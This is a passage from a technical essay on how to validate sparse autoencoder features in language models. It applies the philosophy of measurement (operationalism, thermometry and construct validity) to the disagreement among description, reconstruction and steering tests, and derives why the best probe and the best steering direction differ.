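Noise in the scores lowers the correlation between two measures. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half the variance in each score is noise, the observed correlation is 0.4. Chanin found that the benchmark's measures agreed moderately on how to rank four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average fell to 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. On several measures, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds, and only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance. A low correlation among similar SAEs is therefore poor evidence that the measures capture different properties.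 Noise is a less convincing explanation for latents like "primary", where the two scores differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Which tests researchers have compared

The table groups the comparisons by pair of tests and by whether each one compares individual latents or whole dictionaries. It includes Zhang and Wang's earlier result on dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation. Dominance is only a rough proxy for a latent's contribution to reconstruction.

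| Tests | Unit | Compared on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and control | Latent | 6,800 latents in Gemma 2 (Arad and colleagues) | High input and output scores seldom coincide |
| Description and control | Latent | Fuzzing and intervention scores (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*) | Slight negative correlation |
| Description and control | Latent | Responsive latents in a driving system (*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*) | Positive for three kinds of edit |
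| Description and control | Dictionary | 90 SAEs on three models (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) | Weak positive, $\tau = 0.298$ |
| Description and reconstruction | Latent | Dominant and other latents in over 600 SAEs (Zhang and Wang) | Dominant latents score slightly lower |
| Description and reconstruction | Dictionary | SAEs of different sizes (*SAEBench*) | Both generally improve with size |
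| Reconstruction and control | Latent | Decoder match and ablation in an artificial network (Bal) | Good, apart from inert matches |
| Reconstruction and control | Latent | Contribution to reconstruction and steering effect in a language model | **Empty** |
| Reconstruction and control | Dictionary | Reconstruction and RAVEL scores (*SAEBench*) | Rankings differ, as with Matryoshka SAEs |
| All three | Latent | The same latents in a language model | **Empty** |

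None of these studies fills the two empty cells, although the measurements already exist separately. Researchers could measure three things for each latent in a random sample: its description score on new text, the increase in reconstruction error when they delete it, and how much steering with it at a fixed strength changes the model's output in the way its label predicts. They could repeat each measurement to see how much of any disagreement is noise, and repeat the study with a second dictionary to see whether latents that matter for reconstruction in one have counterparts in the other.

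## What philosophers of measurement say when procedures disagree

Running all three tests on every latent would show how often they disagree, but not what a disagreement means. Physicists faced the same problem with length and temperature, as did psychologists with intelligence and anxiety. They had several procedures for measuring what they took to be one thing, the results didn't match, and they had no independent way to check which was right.

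### One concept for each procedure

One response is to deny that the procedures measure the same thing. Operationalism supports this response, because it holds that a concept means no more than the operations by which scientists measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this view in 1927, partly because of a problem he had measuring high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the known gauges broke down. He had to invent new ways of measuring pressure and ask whether they measured the same thing as the old gauges.

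Bridgman's main example was length. A carpenter measures a table by laying a ruler along it. An astronomer can't lay a ruler to the Moon, so she times a light signal there and back and calculates the distance as $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the round-trip time. A time of 2.56 seconds gives about 384,000 kilometres. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, which Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, labels "length-1" and "length-2". Where both procedures work, they give the same number within experimental error. Bridgman thought this agreement was only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

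He was cautious because Einstein's special theory of relativity had shown that an object's measured length depends on its speed, an effect too small to notice when measuring everyday objects. Procedures that agree in familiar conditions may therefore disagree elsewhere.

An operationalist would likewise take the three tests for features to define three kinds of feature (description, reconstruction and control), and a latent could be one kind without being another. The Golden Gate Bridge latent does well on both the description and control tests, so using one name for both kinds is convenient in its case. But its success would be no reason to expect other latents to pass both tests.

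The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure can never be wrong. If "temperature" means whatever a certain thermometer reads, its readings are still correct after it cracks. Similarly, if a description score defined the feature, Ronge and colleagues could not have called the label "references to coffee" a mistake as long as it scored well.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every change of procedure would create a new concept, so concepts would multiply without end. A description score based on 15 example passages, for instance, would measure something different from a score based on 20. Hempel thought that science aims to connect many observations through a few concepts, and that scientists often revise their procedures as they discover new laws, which they couldn't do if the original procedure fixed the concept's meaning.

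These objections weaken Bridgman's definition of meaning more than they weaken his warning that researchers have to show, rather than assume, that two procedures measure one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism defends a broader version of the view, in which a concept also gets meaning from practical operations that aren't measurements. Its example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were too hot for any existing thermometer. He measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale, converted to Fahrenheit, gave 21,877 degrees for one furnace.

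The chemist John Daniell used ordinary knowledge about heating things to show that the converted scale was wrong, even though he had no better thermometer. The scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but chemists knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel.

Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on networks with random weights. The check relied only on the fact that an untrained network has learned nothing about law or medicine, so it didn't require a better measure of features.

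### How scientists chose a thermometer

Temperature raises a harder problem, because people wanted to measure it before they had a theory of it. People can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid, using a law that connects the two. But testing that law requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works, and this circularity is called the coordination problem.

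It mattered in practice because liquids don't expand evenly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings for three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

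The physicist Ernst Mach argued that no experiment could show which liquid expands most evenly. Until scientists choose a standard liquid, there is no fact about whether the step from 20 to 30 degrees equals the step from 30 to 40. The choice is a convention, like the choice between metres and feet. If the same were true of features, researchers could adopt any of the three tests as the standard, and no evidence could show that they had chosen badly.

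Jean-André De Luc had already tried in the eighteenth century to find the right liquid for a thermometer by experiment. He mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury came closest, but De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and testing it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

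In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. This gave scientists an experimental reason to prefer air, though Mach saw the choice as only a convention. It did not prove that air expands evenly, a point made in NYU's notes on a later chapter.

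Regnault's air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error in its temperature would hardly change the result. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists use imperfect standards to build better ones, then use the better ones to correct the originals. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, gives the freezing point of mercury as an example. Claude Pouillet measured it with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. Each instrument had its own weaknesses, but all the results were near −40 °C.

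Even the boiling point of water, a fixed point for thermometers, varied with the conditions. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. To get a reliable boiling point, scientists had to specify the pressure and the vessel, and measure the temperature of the steam instead of the water. Artificial networks with known features can serve as fixed points for feature tests, although a test that works on them may still fail on a language model.

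Comparability also applies to instruments that people train rather than build by hand. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) imagines two machine-learning thermometers that pass the same accuracy checks but disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all acceptable training runs give nearly the same value for the same observation. Sparse autoencoders are trained instruments too, and many of their latents don't reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

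Regnault's comparability method would not have shown whether to trust mercury or air thermometers if the thermometers of each type had agreed with one another but the two types had disagreed. The three tests for features could end up in the same position, with each test giving repeatable results that conflict with the others' results.

### Construct validity

Psychologists often have to validate a test without a trusted standard to compare it with, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how they can. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers suppose people have and expect to affect test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute.

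In one example, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it also correlates with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. Two procedures measure the same thing if these laws connect both to the same construct, even if nobody can compare the procedures directly. This is why physicists can speak of temperature in both the Sun and a laboratory gas, although no instrument measures both. It also answers Bridgman, because evidence for the laws can justify using one concept even outside the range where the two procedures overlap.

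For a rain latent, the network might include the following predictions:

- The latent activates on descriptions of rain in several languages, including ones that avoid the word "rain".
- It stays inactive on phrases such as "raining blows" that use the word for something else.
- A probe trained on labelled passages finds a similar direction.
- Ablating the latent makes the model worse at answering questions about the weather in a story.

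People who accept different nomological networks will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks on others, while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Differences between published definitions of a feature have the same effect. A failed control test counts heavily against a latent under Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires causal relevance, but less under a definition that requires only that the activations encode a property.

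Construct validity also comes in degrees, and correlations can set limits on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, we can tentatively say that at least 36 per cent of that variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent. Researchers could set similar limits for description scores, for example by measuring how strongly the scores depend on the frequency of a single word.

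Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### A matrix of concepts and tests

Two tests can agree for a bad reason, such as a shared format. To detect this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several attributes with several methods and looking at all the correlations together. Agreement among different measures of one attribute is convergent evidence, and lack of agreement among measures of different attributes is discriminant evidence.

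Campbell and Fiske take one example from a 1937 study of hunger and thirst in animals, which measured each drive with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as two hunger tests on the same wheel did (0.83). But hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box. The wheel scores therefore depended heavily on something about the wheel. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance, and they found a great deal of it in published psychological tests.

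Researchers could make the same kind of matrix for features. Suppose they choose 500 latents, some closely connected to rain or law, some loosely connected, and some unrelated to either, and give each latent six scores. The description score for rain measures how well the label "rain" predicts the latent's activations. The reconstruction score measures how much deleting the latent increases the error on passages about rain, and the control score measures how much steering with the latent makes the model write about rain. The other three scores measure the same things for law.

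The numbers below are invented. Each one is a correlation across the 500 latents. Numbers in brackets compare two runs of the same test, and bold numbers compare different tests of the same concept.

| | Description: rain | Description: law | Reconstruction: rain | Reconstruction: law | Control: rain | Control: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description: rain | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Description: law | 0.15 | (0.88) | | | | |
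| Reconstruction: rain | **0.35** | 0.10 | (0.92) | | | |
| Reconstruction: law | 0.12 | **0.33** | 0.75 | (0.93) | | |
| Control: rain | **0.45** | 0.08 | **0.20** | 0.21 | (0.70) | |
| Control: law | 0.10 | **0.47** | 0.19 | **0.18** | 0.40 | (0.72) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

1. Different tests of the same concept should have correlations clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different tests of different concepts.
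3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts on the same test.
4. The concepts should be related to one another in the same way whichever test researchers use.

The description and control tests seem to share something specific to each concept. Correlations between the two tests are 0.45 and 0.47 for the same concept, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for different concepts. The same-concept correlations are also higher than the correlation between rain and law within the description test (0.15) and within the control test (0.40), although the second margin is small.

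The reconstruction test does badly, because its score for rain correlates more strongly with its score for law (0.75) than with the description score for rain (0.35). One explanation is that some latents are active nearly everywhere, so deleting them increases the error on any passage. The reconstruction score for rain also correlates about as strongly with steering towards law (0.19) as with steering towards rain (0.20), so there is no sign that the reconstruction and steering tests share anything specific to rain.

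The matrix can't show whether the concepts are related in the same way on every test, because it has only two concepts, and so only one relationship. With three concepts, such as rain, snow and law, researchers could check whether rain is closer to snow than to law on all three tests.

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. High reliability doesn't make up for low validity. Training the same SAE twice and finding the same latent is mainly evidence of reliability. Finding the same concept with a probe, or by editing the input, is closer to evidence of validity.

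### Does the attribute have to exist?

In Cronbach and Meehl's account, researchers adopt a construct because it fits into a successful network of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results.

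By this definition, some description scores may not be valid measures of how well a latent represents a concept the network has learned. Something else, such as a latent's response to a single word, must have produced the high scores in Heap and colleagues' random networks. The scores may still be valid measures of that response.

Borsboom's causal condition requires the measured attribute to cause the test score, whereas the control test checks whether changing a latent changes the network's output. A latent can pass the control test because steering activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The latent then causes the change in the output, but its ordinary role in the network doesn't cause the high score, so the score is not a valid measure of that role.

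Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Borsboom's condition is too demanding for abilities such as reasoning in language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He also finds it more informative about constructs than Messick and Kane's account, in which researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a score.

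He considers whether mechanistic interpretability could supply the missing attributes, and finds that its results are mostly about narrow things such as Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who use features to show that a model has a real internal attribute also depend on the description and control tests to find those features, so they would need to validate the tests first.

The philosopher Elina Vessonen takes a position between Borsboom's and Bridgman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, she defends a moderate operationalism about psychological attributes and argues that it is compatible with a cautious realism. Since the 1950s, some psychologists have similarly used operational definitions as provisional tools that don't fix the full meaning of a concept. Interpretability researchers could likewise define a "steering feature" through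 a fixed procedure and stay open to evidence that the procedure picks out something real or needs revising.

### Readings and what researchers infer from them

Some apparent disagreements come from treating a raw score as a finding. Tal distinguishes an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes. An indication is the final state of the instrument, such as the height of a mercury column. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, such as "the soup is at 80 °C, give or take one degree". Researchers need a model of how the instrument works, including its known errors, to infer an outcome from an indication.

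A description score of 0.9 and a control score of 0.2 are both indications, and they don't contradict each other any more than a height contradicts a weight. A conflict arises only when researchers infer from the first score that the network represents rain and from the second that it doesn't. Either inference may depend on a bad model of how the test works.

The activation of a latent is also an indication. The sparsity penalty shrinks activations and sets small ones to zero, so an activation of 0 doesn't show that the feature is absent. The feature could have any strength below the cut-off.

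Absorption needs a different correction. When the latent for words that start with S stays off for "short", the latent for "short" supplies the missing S direction, $p$. Researchers can therefore add up how much all the latents contribute along $p$:

$$\hat{x}_p = \sum_i f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Ignoring the penalty, the "short" latent in the earlier example has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and its decoder vector has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $p$. The sum is $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$, the correct strength, even though the S latent has an activation of 0. Researchers need to know $p$ already to make this correction, perhaps from a probe. They would be using one imperfect instrument to correct another, as Regnault did with his mercury thermometers.

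A measurement outcome should also include an estimate of its uncertainty. When scientists compare atomic clocks, they check whether the clocks agree within their assigned uncertainties. A larger difference shows that somebody has overlooked an error. Comparisons of feature tests seldom allow this check because they seldom give an uncertainty for each latent's score.

### Agreement between independent procedures

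The philosopher William Wimsatt used the word "robust" for things that people can detect in several independent ways. A table is robust because people can see it and touch it, and an optical illusion seldom affects touch as well. The argument works only if the procedures are unlikely to fail for the same reason, because procedures that share a source of error may agree on something that isn't there.

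Tests can be much more likely to make the same mistake when their errors are not independent. Suppose each of three tests wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad latents. If the errors are independent, a bad latent has a one in a thousand chance of passing all three. Now suppose a flaw in the dictionary makes 5 per cent of bad latents pass all three tests, and the remaining errors are independent. Each test still has an error rate of 10 per cent, but the chance that a bad latent passes all three is now about 5 per cent, or 50 times higher.

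The three tests are not independent when researchers run them all on one dictionary, because they rely on an encoder and a decoder that the same training process produced. The description test uses the encoder's activations, the steering version of the control test uses the decoder vectors, and the reconstruction test uses both. In the cube example, the network computes with colour and shape separately, but the "red cube" latent could still pass all three tests, because steering with it would also produce red cubes.

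More independent evidence could come from a probe trained on labelled text, from a dictionary with a different design, or from edits to the input that change one property at a time. These methods aren't fully independent either, since a probe and an SAE could both respond to a common phrase instead of the concept it accompanies. Campbell and Fiske recommend methods that differ as much as possible in where the data come from and how researchers score them.

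### Three diagnoses

When two procedures disagree, one of the instruments may be faulty, both may measure the same quantity but need correction, or they may measure different quantities. Logic alone can't settle which explanation is right, because it is always possible to blame an undiscovered error or to accept both readings as measurements of different quantities. But some kinds of evidence make one explanation much more plausible than the others.

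The best evidence that a test is faulty is that it fails where researchers already know the right answer. The SCR benchmark failed this way in Chanin's audit, which is a reason to distrust it whatever the other tests show. Poor repeatability is also evidence of a fault, as it was for mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. A score that stays high when the thing it should measure is missing, or that hardly changes from one concept to another, is evidence of a fault too. If one test fails these checks and the others pass, researchers have no reason to invent a second kind of feature to explain its results.

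**One quantity and instruments that need correction.** Here the disagreement should follow a pattern that a model of the instrument predicts, and correcting for it should bring the results together. In the invented matrix, the reconstruction scores may depend too much on how often a latent is active. Suppose this frequency $z$ has a correlation of 0.85 with both reconstruction scores and 0.10 with the description score for rain. The correlation between two scores $x$ and $y$ after removing the linear effect of $z$ is

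$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Correcting for frequency lowers the correlation between reconstruction for rain and reconstruction for law from 0.75 to 0.10, and raises the correlation between reconstruction and description for rain from 0.35 to 0.51. This would support the view that reconstruction and description partly measure the same thing and that frequency had hidden it. Researchers must justify the correction by what they know about the instrument, because anyone who tries enough corrections will find one that makes two scores agree. The correction should also work on latents that they didn't use to choose it.

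Procedures that disagree may be measuring different quantities. This is plausible when each procedure is repeatable, gives the right answer in known cases, and still disagrees with the others after known errors are corrected. The evidence is stronger if researchers can change one quantity without changing the other. For example, a mixture of ice and water absorbs heat as the ice melts, but a working thermometer in it stays at 0 °C, because heat and temperature are different quantities. For features, researchers would look for one change that makes a latent better for detection but not for steering, and another that does the reverse.

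Each quantity should also predict something that the other doesn't. Otherwise, giving them separate names only records that two scores differ. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a construct when predictions fail, as when psychologists distinguish types of anxiety, but they require new data to test the revised theory. If researchers divide features into detectors and controls after seeing which latents pass which tests, the division will fit those latents automatically. To test the division, they would have to use it to predict results for latents they haven't yet tested.

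## Why the best detecting direction and the best steering direction differ

A direction can detect a property well and steer badly even if the network stores that property in a single variable. A detector improves when its direction cancels out noise, but adding that direction to an activation also changes parts of the activation that may have nothing to do with the property. Researchers should therefore expect some disagreement between the description test and the control test, and they can calculate part of it in advance.

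### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

Suppose researchers have activations from passages that mention rain and from passages that don't, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and it is a common steering direction. It ignores how much activations vary among passages of the same class. The Fisher discriminant, a standard direction for a probe, corrects for that variation:

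$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, the matrix of how much each coordinate varies within a class and how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. The gap between the class averages, relative to the spread within each class, is largest along $w$.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. Rainy passages average $(1, 0)$ and dry ones average $(0, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Then

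$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The best probe points along $(1, -0.8)$, about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. The second coordinate can't distinguish rainy passages from dry ones by itself, because its average is 0 in both classes. But it shares much of its random variation with the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the classes stays at 1. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the area under the ROC curve rises from about 0.76 to 0.88. (This area is the chance that a random rainy passage scores higher than a random dry one.)

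How well the probe steers depends on what later layers read. The table shows how much that quantity changes after a push of length 1 in each direction:

| What later layers read | Push along the mean difference | Push along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0.78 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | −0.62 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 1 | 0.16 |
| $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ | 1 | 1.28 |

If the model writes more about rain when $h_2$ rises, pushing along the rain probe makes it write less about rain. In the last row, though, later layers subtract the noise in the same way as the probe, so the probe steers better than the mean difference. All four rows are compatible with the same activations and labels.

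### From a probe to a pattern

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain recordings. A decoder that predicts what a person is doing may give a large weight to a sensor that picks up only noise, because that sensor helps to cancel noise in the others. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it could mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, therefore distinguished a decoder's weights from its activation pattern, which shows how the signal appears across the sensors. For a single probe $w$, the pattern is

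$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the average change in one coordinate when the probe's score rises by 1.

If half the passages in the example are rainy, the gap between the classes raises the variance of the first coordinate to 1.25. Multiplying $\Sigma_h$ by $(1, -0.8)$ gives $(0.61, 0)$, and dividing by 0.61 gives $(1, 0)$, which is the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the Fisher discriminant always converts in this way. If a share $\pi$ of the examples have the property, then

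$$\Sigma_h \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

The bracket is a single number, so the result points along $\Delta\mu$.

Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because decoders can give weight to places with no relevant signal. But the resulting pattern only describes how activations vary in the data. It is $(1, 0)$ for every row of the table above, including the one where later layers ignore $h_1$.

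### Why a probe is not a displacement

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different kinds of object. A probe is like a list of prices, and a steering vector is like a change in the quantities in a shopping basket. You can multiply prices by quantities to get a cost, but it makes no sense to add them together.

Probes and displacements change in opposite ways when the units change, just as switching from kilograms to grams makes a shop's quantities 1,000 times larger and its prices per unit 1,000 times smaller. Suppose someone multiplies the second coordinate of the activations by 10 and adjusts the next layer so that the network's outputs stay the same. The probe $(1, -0.8)$ becomes $(1, -0.08)$, because it has to give the same scores as before, while the displacement $(1, -0.8)$ becomes $(1, -8)$. Adding the probe to the activation therefore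 has a different effect after the rescaling, although the network computes the same thing.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". They study the last step of a language model, where each token $y$ has an output vector $\gamma_y$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$, where $h$ is the activation.

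One way to convert a probe into a displacement is to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product, which converts the probe by multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Steering along the converted direction for gender should change the difference in logits between "king" and "queen" but not the difference between "king" and "King". The later paper criticises this approach because two tokens can keep the same difference in logits while both become much less likely, if the logits of other tokens rise.

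The newer method, dual steering, works with the average output vector under the model's current predictions:

$$\phi(h) = \sum_y p_y\,\gamma_y$$

Instead of adding a multiple of $w$ to $h$, it looks for an activation $h'$ with $\phi(h') = \phi(h) + t w$. Park and colleagues prove that if some activation with a chosen probe score changes the output distribution least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, it has this form. For a small step $\varepsilon$, the displacement is

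$$\Delta h = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma \mid h)^{-1} w$$

Unlike the causal inner product, this uses a covariance that depends on what the model currently predicts.

Suppose a model can complete "He is my" with only three tokens, whose output vectors are $(0,0)$ for "father", $(1,0)$ for "mother" and $(0,1)$ for "friend". The probe for gender is $(1,0)$, because $h_1$ is the logarithm of how much likelier "mother" is than "father". Researchers want to make "mother" three times as likely as "father":

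| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Adding the probe to the activation | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Dual steering | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both methods reach the target, but only dual steering leaves "friend" unchanged. It does this by adding about $(2.2, 1.1)$ to the activation, which also changes the second coordinate, even though the probe doesn't use it.

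In experiments on the language model Gemma 3 4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP 2, dual steering preserved unrelated probabilities better than adding the probe. Ordinary steering often kept the total probability of the relevant token pairs stable when the direction was a mean difference between activations, which is already a displacement. Dual steering has so far worked only on the final representations, but most steering is done in earlier layers. The proof that it changes unrelated probabilities as little as possible assumes that the probe's score determines the probability of the concept for every activation. Park and colleagues call this requirement stringent.

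Dual steering and the activation pattern both turn a probe into a displacement, but for different purposes. The activation pattern is how activations usually change in ordinary text when the probe's score rises, while dual steering finds a change that has few side effects on the output. The two displacements can point in different directions, so there is no single correct way to convert a probe.

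### How far apart the directions are in language models

Sadeghi and Becker measured where the best probe and the best steering direction lie on a path between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects strongly for the covariance, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. The natural unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 1 in the rain example. There, setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives $(1, -0.4)$, which is 22 degrees from the mean difference, and setting $\lambda = 10\tau$ gives a direction 4 degrees from it.

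The experiments covered truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A stronger push has a larger effect on both the target behaviour and unrelated behaviour, so the experiments compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. The measure of steering was how far it shifted the model's predictions towards a true answer over the best false one, or towards positive words over negative ones.

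In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near $\lambda = \tau$. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering direction was much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect.

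For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, partly because the probe used whole reviews while steering used shortened ones with an added phrase. When both used the same text, the direction at $\tau$ had only 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts instead raised the relative effect of the direction at $\tau$ to 1.3 times that of the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference became much weaker. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

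A wider test covered ten layers of each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes. "Best" here includes every direction within one standard error of the top score, and the ranges for steering and probing overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The 60 results are not independent, because they come from three models and two datasets, but the pattern is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of layer.

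The distinction between probes and displacements also matters when researchers transfer directions between models. If a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ converts activations of model A into activations of model B, a displacement $\delta$ becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ needs the reverse map and becomes $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. With these rules, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's own above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this share was smaller than the share the probes kept. Sadeghi and Becker note that the two shares measure different things and that part of the loss may come from the maps.

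### Why observation alone doesn't fix the effect of an intervention

The networks in the first table would all produce the same activations on the same passages. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a proof based on this idea in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose one prompt has activations $(0,0)$ and output 0, and another has activations $(1,0)$ and output 1. The functions $h_1$, $h_1 + 5h_2$ and $h_1 - 5h_2$ all fit these data, but increasing $h_2$ by 1 changes their outputs by 0, 5 and −5 respectively. Correlations, probes and description scores depend only on the observed activations and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the three functions.

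The proof applies when part of the average push lies outside the span of the differences between observed activations. In the experiments, each group had at most 11 comparable prompts, so those differences spanned at most 10 dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside that span. With a large and varied body of text, the differences would span more dimensions, and the proof would rule out less.

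Researchers who have the network's weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which gives the change in output per small step in any direction. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as its average predicted effect:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

$F$ is the output, $\nabla F$ is its gradient, and $\Delta(h)$ is the change the intervention makes to the activation. A probe also implies a prediction, $\rho$, which is its regression slope multiplied by the average change in its score. The difference $\rho - \alpha$ splits exactly into three terms, and the paper gives a small example of each:

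| Source of the gap | Example | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output curves between observed points (Stein residual) | $h$ is −1 or 1, the output is $h^3$, and the push is +1 | 1 | 3 |
| The probe's score varies with something the push leaves alone (omitted variable) | $h_1 = h_2$ in all text, the output is $h_2$, and the push changes only $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| The size of the change varies with the network's sensitivity (edit–gradient covariance) | $h$ is 0 or 2, the output is $h^2/4$, and the intervention sets $h$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

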